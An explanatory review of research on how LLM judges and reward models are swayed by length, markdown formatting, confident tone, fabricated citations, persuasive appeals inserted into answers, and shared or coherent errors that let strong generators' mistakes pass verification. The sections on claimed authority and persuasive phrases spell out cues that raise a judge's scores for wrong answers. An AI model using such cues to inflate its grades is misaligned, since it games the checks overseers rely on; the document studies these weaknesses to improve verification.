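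The correction also improved selection only slightly. When the five reward models chose among 64 solutions per GSM8K problem, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length evidently had little influence on the scores of solutions that one generator wrote to the same problem, even before the correction. So, at least on school maths, length explains few of the wrong answers that best-of-N returns with these models.

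### Informativeness

A long answer often contains more claims, and a judge that prefers it may be rewarding the claims rather than the length. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They call an answer more informative if it adds more explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, the question was what a park was called. People preferred the answer that explained that the name wasn't visible. The other answer gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show the name.

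To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and told it to ignore correctness. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they had preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the pairs where they had preferred the less informative one. Removing the image lowered overall accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

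Length accounts for part of this gap, but correcting for length alone would leave most of it. When the two answers were nearly equal in length, the gap was 44.6 points for GPT-4o, down from 59.0, and 33.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, down from 40.6.

The second group of pairs may be harder, which would exaggerate the measured bias. The comparison with people is also circular because their choices are the labels, so they score 100% on both groups by definition. A new set of human markers might show some of the same preference.

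Zou and colleagues first had the judge answer the question itself and compare the candidates with its own answer. Accuracy on the second group rose to 31.8%, but accuracy on the first fell to 80.7% because the judge rejected true details that its own answer had left out. Their better method, BIRCH, has the judge correct both candidates against the image, merge the corrected versions into one reference, and compare the candidates with that. GPT-4o then reached 90.1% on the first group and 45.3% on the second. In a test on another model, BIRCH took about twice as long to run. The judge was still wrong more often than right when the more informative answer was the worse one. Sometimes the false detail survived into the merged reference, and sometimes the judge preferred the answer containing it even though the reference was correct.

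### Formatting

Soumik also gave the judges 50 pairs, in both orders, with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge except Llama, this was well above its preference for padding. On maths questions, Gemini Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time.

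Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They preferred markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of pairs. Two people are a very small sample, but their disagreement suggests the choice was close to arbitrary. Four of the five judges, however, chose markdown on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini Pro's to +0.60.

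A judge can strongly prefer polished formatting when two answers are equally good, yet still usually choose the correct answer when one is wrong. In Yin and colleagues' test, where wrong answers to school maths problems had polished formatting and correct ones did not, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose the correct answer in 95.2% of pairs and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. But these problems are easy for current models. Formatting could have much more influence when the judge can't find the error, because the two answers would then seem closer to equally good. This is an inference from the two experiments, neither of which varied how hard the error was to spot.

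### When length and polish do go with quality

A judge should arguably give some weight to these features. The longer answer was better in every truncation pair, and people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of Zou and colleagues' pairs. Borisov and colleagues also cite Hu et al. (2024), who found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

Formatting can be evidence that an answer is correct. If 60% of a generator's correct answers have headings and only 40% of its wrong ones do, seeing headings multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.5. A judge that couldn't check the content would do better by using this cue than by ignoring it.

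But the multiplier applies only to that generator and that set of questions. If the generator starts putting headings on every answer, the multiplier drops to 1, and a bonus for headings no longer helps the judge identify correct answers. For some generators, the multiplier may be below 1. Borisov and colleagues cite measurements by Zhang et al. (2025) in which verbose answers were often less accurate than concise ones and verbosity was associated with signs of uncertainty.

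A judge's benchmark score also depends on the mix of questions. GPT-4o scored 66.5% in the image test, where the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of pairs. If the pairs were split evenly, its accuracies on the two kinds of pair would average 56%, not far above guessing. A judge can therefore get a respectable score mainly because the cue it follows is right most of the time, and a person or training process that learns about the cue can change how often it is right.

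Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the score when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. They don't ask for scores to be unrelated to length altogether. The distinction matters because penalising length made the newer reward models reject correct solutions.

### Confidence

Expressions of certainty are easier to isolate, because a short phrase can change how sure an answer sounds without changing what it claims. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested such phrases in single ratings and comparisons. All the judges, including GPT-4o, scored answers lower when they contained these phrases, and lower still when the phrase expressed doubt.

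Some of that could be fair, since a firm correct answer is more useful than a hedged one. The damage comes when a hedge pushes a correct answer below a confident wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested this on their five reward models with multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They compared answers that opened by admitting uncertainty with answers that simply stated the choice. A good reward model should rank them in this order:

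correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the models reversed the last step, usually preferring the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. Hedging also reduced the share of correct answers that beat a direct wrong answer, by 22.6 percentage points on average. On school maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

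The preference for directness also depended little on whether the reward model could otherwise identify the correct answer. In both cases, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on essentially every maths question.

Removing an "uncertainty direction" by the method used for length reduced the average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. On PlausibleQA, one of the four datasets, Skywork-Llama-8B then preferred the direct version of the correct answer 74.3% of the time when it knew the answer and 23.1% when it did not. The preference for directness had obscured useful information about the model's uncertainty.

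Prompted judges did much better in the test by Yin and colleagues, which used factual questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model rewrote the wrong answers to sound assertive and the correct ones to sound tentative. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%.

These results don't show that prompted judges are immune. Fein and colleagues' answers contained no working, so the reward models had little else to judge by, while the judges in the second test may have already known the facts. Yin and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the same pairs without the change in tone, so we can't tell what share of the errors confidence caused. There is little direct evidence about wrong answers, and neither experiment tests the more worrying case of a long, confident solution with a subtle mistake.

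### Claimed authority

Invented academic citations had a much larger effect on the same three judges. Yin and colleagues added fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the correct ones plain. They then tried two remedies, a warning in the prompt that described this bias and a self-critique in which the judge looked for the bias in its first verdict and then decided again.

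| Judge | Correct choices, standard prompt | With a warning | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Gemma 4 did no better than a coin toss. This test also has no baseline without the added cues, but the confidence test is a rough substitute because its questions came from the same source. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 1% on the confidence test and 21% on this one. It could presumably recognise most of the false answers, so the citations probably caused most of the additional errors.

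The warning corrected 62 of Opus's 106 mistakes, and the self-critique corrected only 28. In many of the cases the self-critique left uncorrected, Opus identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A critique prompt about "any systematic bias", without naming one, raised accuracy only to 80.8%. Developers who rely on warnings therefore benefit from knowing in advance which cue to name.

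Judges that can check the evidence themselves may still defer to claimed authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests judges that can inspect the system they are evaluating. In one example, two judges checked a database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false assessment, attributed to an expert, that contradicted this finding. It deferred to the expert and failed the run, scoring it 0.70, while the other judge scored it 0.99. This error is a false rejection, not the acceptance of a wrong answer.

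Fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models in work by Chen et al. (2024), cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

### Persuasive phrases

A writer can also address the judge directly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested 14 judges on up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with a deliberate error in the calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the reasoning could still be followed. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added phrase meant to deceive them.

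The phrases made seven kinds of appeal: to the judge's earlier verdicts (consistency), to what most people think (majority), to an expert's approval (authority), to the judge's own role (identity), to the effort behind the solution (reciprocity), to hardship (pity), and to vanity (flattery). The table covers the four judges with detailed results (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen 2.5) on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases for each appeal.

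| Appeal | Cases in which the score rose | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

The largest rise from a single phrase was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but the individual results are more mixed. GPT-4o gave lower scores in 28 of 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, and appeals to the majority lowered the score by between 2.6% and 6.5% each time. It seems often to have marked solutions down for containing the phrases.

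The scores without a persuasive phrase are more worrying than these shifts. GPT-3.5-turbo's average scores for the faulty solutions ranged from 3.88 to 4.40 out of 5, and GPT-4o's ranged from 2.58 to 3.29. Partial credit may be fair for a mostly sound solution, but a system that accepted anything above 3 would have accepted many of the faulty solutions even without persuasion.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 raised its scores in more cases than the 8-billion version did, and GPT-4o did so in more cases than GPT-4o mini. All 14 judges date from April 2025 or earlier, so the experiment can't show whether current models behave the same way.

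Hwang and colleagues ran their follow-up tests on Qwen 2.5 14B. Combining two appeals had a larger effect than using one, and consistency combined with identity raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%. When the judge compared two solutions directly, adding an appeal to consistency to one solution raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, almost entirely by turning ties into wins. Instructing the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened the appeals to consistency and pity but had little effect on those to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning tended to increase the effect, because the persuasive phrases appeared in its justification.

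Since every solution was wrong, the experiment can't show whether a phrase makes a judge more lenient towards all answers, which would raise both the true and the false acceptance rate, or makes it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, to separate these effects in judges that look at images. It also finds that, with the image, question and answer held fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted verdicts by about as much on average as text written to persuade.

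### Coherence

A plausible explanation persuades partly because its steps fit together. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models for maths check that a solution answers the question or only that it is internally consistent. They removed or altered parts of the reward model's input, then measured how well it still chose among a generator's solutions. They hid the question in one test, paired each solution with the wrong question in another, and removed half of the steps in two others.

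The table gives average accuracy over four maths benchmarks. In the first two columns, process reward models of two sizes chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. In the third, a reward model that scores whole solutions chose among eight solutions from a small Llama model.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen solutions, 1.5B reward model | Qwen solutions, 7B reward model | Llama solutions, 8B reward model |
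|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Full solution, wrong question | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 64.5% | 32.6% |

Without the question, selection by the reward models kept most of its benefit. With the Llama solutions, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 32.2%, about 70% of the full gain. The differences in the Qwen columns are small enough that chance could have affected them. On two of the four benchmarks, the 1.5B model did slightly better without the question.

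Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models score structural consistency and don't verify that the reasoning follows from the problem. The experiment supports only a weaker claim, because a solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, and a reader can find an arithmetic slip or a contradiction without seeing the original problem. The reward models could therefore perform well without the question and still be checking the steps. Giving them the wrong question removed the entire benefit for the Llama solutions, which shows that they do use the question when they have it.

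The experiment does show the kind of error that such checking would miss, in which a solution misreads the question in its first line and reasons correctly from there. The later steps are consistent, so only a careful comparison with the question reveals the mistake. A scalar reward model gave a score of 0.999 to one such solution, which overlooked the word "each" in the price of two streaming services.

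## Why the errors of stronger generators are harder to catch

When stronger generators are wrong, they seem more likely than weaker ones to have made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. The main evidence is in *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou and colleagues measured how often language models accept one another's wrong answers.

### Fifteen models as generators and judges

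The researchers used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question from 12 benchmarks 64 times. Eight of the benchmarks cover maths, with 2,347 problems from school exercises to olympiad questions. The other four supplied 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key.

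Every model then judged answers from all 15, including its own. For each question and generator, the researchers drew eight of the 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The judge was given the question and one answer, with no reference answer, and wrote an explanation before its verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". All the judges were therefore generative verifiers, although they were general-purpose models not specially trained to check answers.

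Strong generators tend to fail on harder problems, so simply comparing how often judges rejected each generator's wrong answers would be unfair. The researchers therefore kept only the problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. For each problem, they picked one wrong answer per generator at random, and they averaged the results over eight such draws.

On maths, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Meta's fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subject areas. The rates at which judges accepted correct answers changed less. Most were already above 70%, and they approached 100% for the strongest generators.

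Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. With a false acceptance rate of 32%, the precision formula gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.32), so an accepted answer has a 74% chance of being correct. With a false acceptance rate of 83%, the chance is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.83), or 52%, which is only slightly more than the 50% chance it had before the judge saw it.

This comparison assumes that both generators are right equally often, but a stronger generator also makes fewer errors, so its accepted answers can still be as reliable even if its errors are harder to catch. The false acceptance rate is 2.6 times as high for Qwen3-32B, so the odds that its answers are correct must also be 2.6 times as high to give the same precision. If the weaker generator is right 50% of the time, the stronger one must be right 72% of the time to match its precision. If the stronger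 generator is right 90% of the time, 91% of its accepted answers are correct, compared with 74% for the weaker one, but the judge raised that share by only about one percentage point.

### Surface errors and coherent errors

Zhou and colleagues propose that weak and strong generators make different kinds of errors. In an invented question, a train leaves at 9:40, travels for 85 minutes and stops for another 10 on the way. The correct answer for its arrival time is 11:15.

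A weak generator might write that a train trip takes 95 minutes, that 95 minutes after 9:40 is 11:15, and that the train therefore arrives at 11:25. The last statement contradicts the one before it, and a judge can spot this without solving the problem or even reading the question.

A strong generator might assume that the 85 minutes include the stop and write that the train arrives 85 minutes after 9:40, at 11:05. The addition is correct, so a judge has to go back to the question to find the mistake, as with the overlooked "each" in the streaming prices.

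One pair of answers from the study shows the same contrast. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely the sum of the two primes is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then included that case in its total, got a probability of 1 and concluded that the sum could never be odd. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this answer, pointed out the mistake and calculated 13/18 itself.

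GPT-4o's answer to the same question contained one early mistake. It reasoned that both numbers must be odd because there is only one even prime, which overlooks the case where both people pick 2. The remaining steps followed correctly from that premise and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the false premise in its explanation, although it had solved the problem correctly when it judged the other answer. The obvious contradiction in that other answer may have prompted it to do its own calculation, and GPT-4o's solution contained nothing similar.

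The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so they also looked for the pattern on a larger scale. They had GPT-4.1 mini search 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors became less common as generators got stronger. The paper also cites Yin, Sun et al. (2025), who found a similar shift in maths word problems, from basic calculation mistakes to more sophisticated reasoning failures.

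This analysis supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4.1 mini is a language-model judge too and may overlook contradictions in well-written answers, although it was told that every answer was wrong. The analysis also shows only that surface errors and rejection rates both fall as generators improve. A more direct test would compare how often judges reject wrong answers with and without surface errors from the same generator.

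### Hard problems and the judge's own mistakes

Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. The study measured difficulty by how often the 15 generators solved a problem on average, and divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty.

The likely reason is that judges often compare the candidate with their own solution, like the hidden solver in Chen and colleagues' model. In one puzzle, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the same colour, and the bags match again if he returns either of those two. The probability of a match is therefore 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o rejected this correct answer. It argued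 that Bob had to return one specific ball out of six, which would make the probability 1/6, but it gave 1/5.

In a larger sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. This count was also made by GPT-4.1 mini, so the figure is approximate.

A judge that works this way can do worse than random guessing, which has a balanced accuracy of 50%. If the judge always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on hard questions in the ordinary-language group, which includes three-option questions.

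Judges that are better at solving problems are usually better at checking them, but the link is strongest at medium difficulty. On a group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged solutions with a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies as judges differed by about 0.1. So a judge may know how to solve a problem and still miss a subtle mistake in another model's solution.

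### Other explanations for the drop

#### Harder problems

Using a shared set of problems removes most of the concern that strong generators' errors come from harder questions, because the set includes one wrong answer from every generator for each problem. Difficulty also had no consistent effect on how often judges rejected wrong answers, so having more hard problems probably wouldn't cause such a large drop in the rejection rate anyway.

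However, this control excludes any problem that even one generator solved in all 64 attempts. The rejection rates therefore describe problems on which the best generators sometimes fail, and they may not apply to easier ones.

#### Mislabelled answers

If the study labels a correct answer as incorrect and the judge accepts it, the study counts a false acceptance even though the judge was right. This could affect strong generators more, because they make fewer real errors, so mislabelled answers would be a larger share of those marked incorrect.

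Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid labeling correct answers as wrong. When their first program couldn't match an answer to the key, they tried other matching programs and then had two language models compare them. Some labels are probably still wrong, but the drop is too large for that to be the main cause. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 32% of wrong answers from either generator. About four-fifths of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers would then have to be correct for the measured acceptance rate to reach 83%.

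#### Similar generators and judges

Another weakness of the comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B is that the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, belongs to the same family as the stronger generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that judges that are better at solving problems accept more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answers as each other, even if different companies built them.

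A strong judge might therefore accept a strong generator's mistake because it would have made the same one. But shared mistakes can't explain the whole trend, since nearly all of the 15 judges rejected fewer errors from stronger generators, and many of those judges were weak or from other model families. Strong models also don't make all the same mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking differ enough that their agreement on an answer is still useful evidence.

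One result suggests that similarity contributes. On the ordinary-language questions, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, but Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

Researchers can estimate the two effects separately. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Their statistical model adjusts for how readily judges in general accept each generator's errors, then estimates how much more lenient each judge is towards its own errors. Extending this method to families of models could show how much of the drop in Zhou and colleagues' data comes from similarity.

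#### Errors that survive the generator's own checks

A strong generator may also find and correct its more obvious errors before it gives an answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such a phrase doesn't prove that the model checked anything.

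Self-checking by a generator could raise a judge's false acceptance rate even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose, for example, that a generator makes 70 surface errors and 30 coherent ones, and a judge accepts 20% of the surface errors and 90% of the coherent ones. The judge accepts 14 + 27 = 41 of the 100 errors, a false acceptance rate of 41%. Now suppose the generator first checks its own answers, catches each type of error as reliably as the judge does, and corrects the errors it catches. Only 14 surface errors and 27 coherent ones remain, and the judge accepts about 27 of these 41. Its false acceptance rate rises to 66%, although it accepts fewer wrong answers in total.

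Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, develops a mathematical theory of this effect for repeated checks. In one example, half of the answers are correct, and each check accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer had a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be 4.7%, because wrong answers that pass the early checks are more likely to pass the later ones. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

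Self-checking probably explains less of the drop from 68% to 17%, because Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its long "thinking" mode switched off. It may matter more for current reasoning models, which usually do much of their checking in that mode.

### Reasoning models and frontier models

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as judges with thinking mode switched on. The judges still rejected errors from stronger generators less often, but their rejection rates fell only to moderate levels. They also rejected wrong answers more often on easier problems, which the judges without thinking mode had not done. Longer reasoning seems to reduce the effect but not remove it.

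The trend also appeared on maths problems with Qwen3-235B, a model more than three times as large as any open model in the main experiment. Qwen2.5-72B still rejected fewer errors from stronger generators when prompted to solve the problem first or to check the solution step by step.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested stronger models on harder problems. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer 80 recent olympiad-level questions, and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematically trained annotators then marked all 1,860 steps, with several rounds of review, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. This labelling means the results don't depend on matching final answers to a key.

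All three models, when judging the solutions, caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude was also clearly the weakest generator, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. The experiment supports the general trend, but three generators are too few to show how consistently it holds. The experiment is also not fully independent of the first study, since both papers came largely from Salesforce and share two authors.

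More recent results suggest that strong judges can still detect many of strong generators' errors. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) contains 300 research-level proof tasks in theoretical computer science. In an experiment with two current models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, one model's critiques of the other's proofs distinguished correct proofs from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.854 to 0.896. This means that a randomly chosen correct proof would outscore a randomly chosen incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time, but the AUC doesn't show how many incorrect proofs get the highest scores.

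Neither of these studies uses 2026 models to repeat the full comparison of 15 generators and 15 judges, so the drop from 68% to 17% is better treated as an example of the effect than as an estimate of its size today.

### Where judging helps most

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much filtering by a judge improves a generator's answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the improvement was largest for weak to medium generators. These generators produce enough correct answers for the filter to keep, and many of their errors are easy to reject. Strong generators gain less, partly because their errors are harder to catch and partly because they have less room to improve. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, even with a perfect judge.

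Filtering can therefore bring a weaker generator close to a stronger one. On 181 maths problems that the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. This is one of the more favourable cases, and over whole subject areas filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

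On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% without a judge and 95.4% with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it solved the problems itself. It wrote an average of 193 tokens as a judge and 482 as a generator, so using a strong model only to check a small one's answers can save money. But the three scores are within two points of each other, and the judge added little because Qwen3-4B already solved most of the problems.

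#### Whether a stronger judge is worth the cost

Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference when generators were strong. Neither judge improved the strong generators' accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. The two judges also differed little on very easy and very hard problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger judge can't by itself overcome the basic difficulty of verification.

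Pandit and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic. They report the mean and harmonic mean of the rates at which each judge accepted correct steps and rejected wrong ones, so we can estimate both rates. Qwen2.5-72B rejected only about 15% of wrong steps, GPT-4.1 about 14%, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44%, and GPT-5 at least 79%. The weaker judges accepted nearly every step, right or wrong, so upgrading from one to another would have achieved little, while upgrading to GPT-5 made a large difference.

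The two studies are compatible if a judge needs a minimum level of ability to detect a strong generator's errors. Pandit and colleagues suggest that such a minimum exists, and both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o may have been below it for the strongest generators in the earlier study. If so, a developer who compares two judges below that minimum could wrongly conclude that better judges don't help.

It is less clear whether a judge can be weaker than the generator. Pandit and colleagues are optimistic because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a judge can match the generator's score without catching any errors. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, a judge that accepts every step judges 60% of them correctly. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports the opposite result on tasks such as multiple-choice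 reasoning and programming, where models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems.

#### Judges that go out of date

Training a judge on one generation of models doesn't fully prepare it for the next. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by the same generator. The weaker group of generators solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the stronger group solved 42% to 50%.

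Judges trained on the weaker group's answers were less accurate on the stronger group's, for all three base models and all three training methods. Training on the stronger group's answers consistently improved accuracy on that group, and these judges also did fairly well on answers from the older, weaker generators. At least some of the errors were therefore detectable, and the first judges had lacked suitable training examples.

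Labeling examples to train a verifier requires finding the errors in them, which becomes harder as generators improve. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that uses more computation to check and automatically label new proofs that are hard to verify, then trains a better verifier on those labels.

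## Errors that generator and judge share

If a judge would have given the same wrong answer as the generator, it can accept that answer even when it isn't written persuasively. Chen and colleagues model a judge that accepts any candidate matching its own answer. In their model, a judge that solves 70% of four-option questions accepts 10% of wrong candidates if its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's.

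Kim and colleagues measured how far real models depart from that assumption. They compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. That raises the false acceptance rate in the example from 10% to 18%. The rate rises further if both models tend to fail on the same questions. A judge that fails half of the questions the generator fails would accept 30% of the generator's wrong answers.

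The researchers then used the best model from each company as a judge, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

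### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues studied how this similarity affects a judge's practical value. They used 37 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks covering maths, science, general knowledge, common sense, Sudoku, logic problems and matrix multiplication. The judges received a question and a solution, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

Their main measure is verifier gain:

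verifier gain = the judge's precision − the generator's accuracy.

If a generator is right half the time and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, the gain in accuracy is 25 percentage points. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it produces no gain.

The researchers tested the measure by running rejection sampling with 144 combinations of generator and judge. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts per problem than with three, though it predicted it in both cases. It can still overstate the improvement, because precision pools all accepted answers, which gives easy questions more weight. For example, suppose a generator succeeds 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The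 judge's pooled precision is 90%, which gives a gain of 40 points. Rejection sampling returns a correct answer to 99% of the easy questions but only 50% of the hard ones, so accuracy rises from 50% to 74%.

#### Own, same-family and other-family answers

The models gained least from checking their own answers, and stronger models gained no more from it than weaker ones. Gains were somewhat larger when a judge checked other models from its family, and largest when it checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

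Training models to reason had a similar effect. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models' answers by 35.4% on average and made the models considerably more useful as judges of answers from other model families. But compared with the versions without this training, the trained models also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves.

The researchers also used text embeddings to measure how similar two models' solutions were in meaning and wording. Judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, even when the judge and generator came from different model families.

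Gains were also larger on maths, Sudoku and logic problems than on questions of knowledge. A judge can check a completed Sudoku by applying the rules, even if it couldn't solve the puzzle. But checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as supplying it, so a judge with the same gap in knowledge as the generator cannot detect the error.

#### Has the generator already checked its answer?

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain so little from judging themselves because they have often checked their work already. Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models gained almost nothing from another round of checking, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which rarely check their own work, gained more.

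The self-checking explanation is compatible with shared errors. The mistakes left after a model checks its own work are the ones it didn't detect, and a different model might still detect them. But self-checking doesn't readily explain why similarity also matters between models from different families.

Generator strength is a more serious complication. When a strong model checks its own answers, the errors come from a strong generator, so they are harder for most judges to catch, and there is less room for improvement. When it checks answers from other model families, its results are averaged over many weaker generators. Some of the difference between self-checking and cross-family checking could therefore arise even if no models shared any errors. To separate these effects, several judges have to mark the same wrong answers.

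### The own-error test

Jin and colleagues ran such a test with six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model first answered questions from five datasets. The researchers kept all 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, which produced 122,364 verdicts. The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but not which model had written it.

Hiding who wrote an answer matters because a model may treat its own work differently when it knows the work is its own. Han cites Tsui (2025), who found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when the errors came from an outside source.

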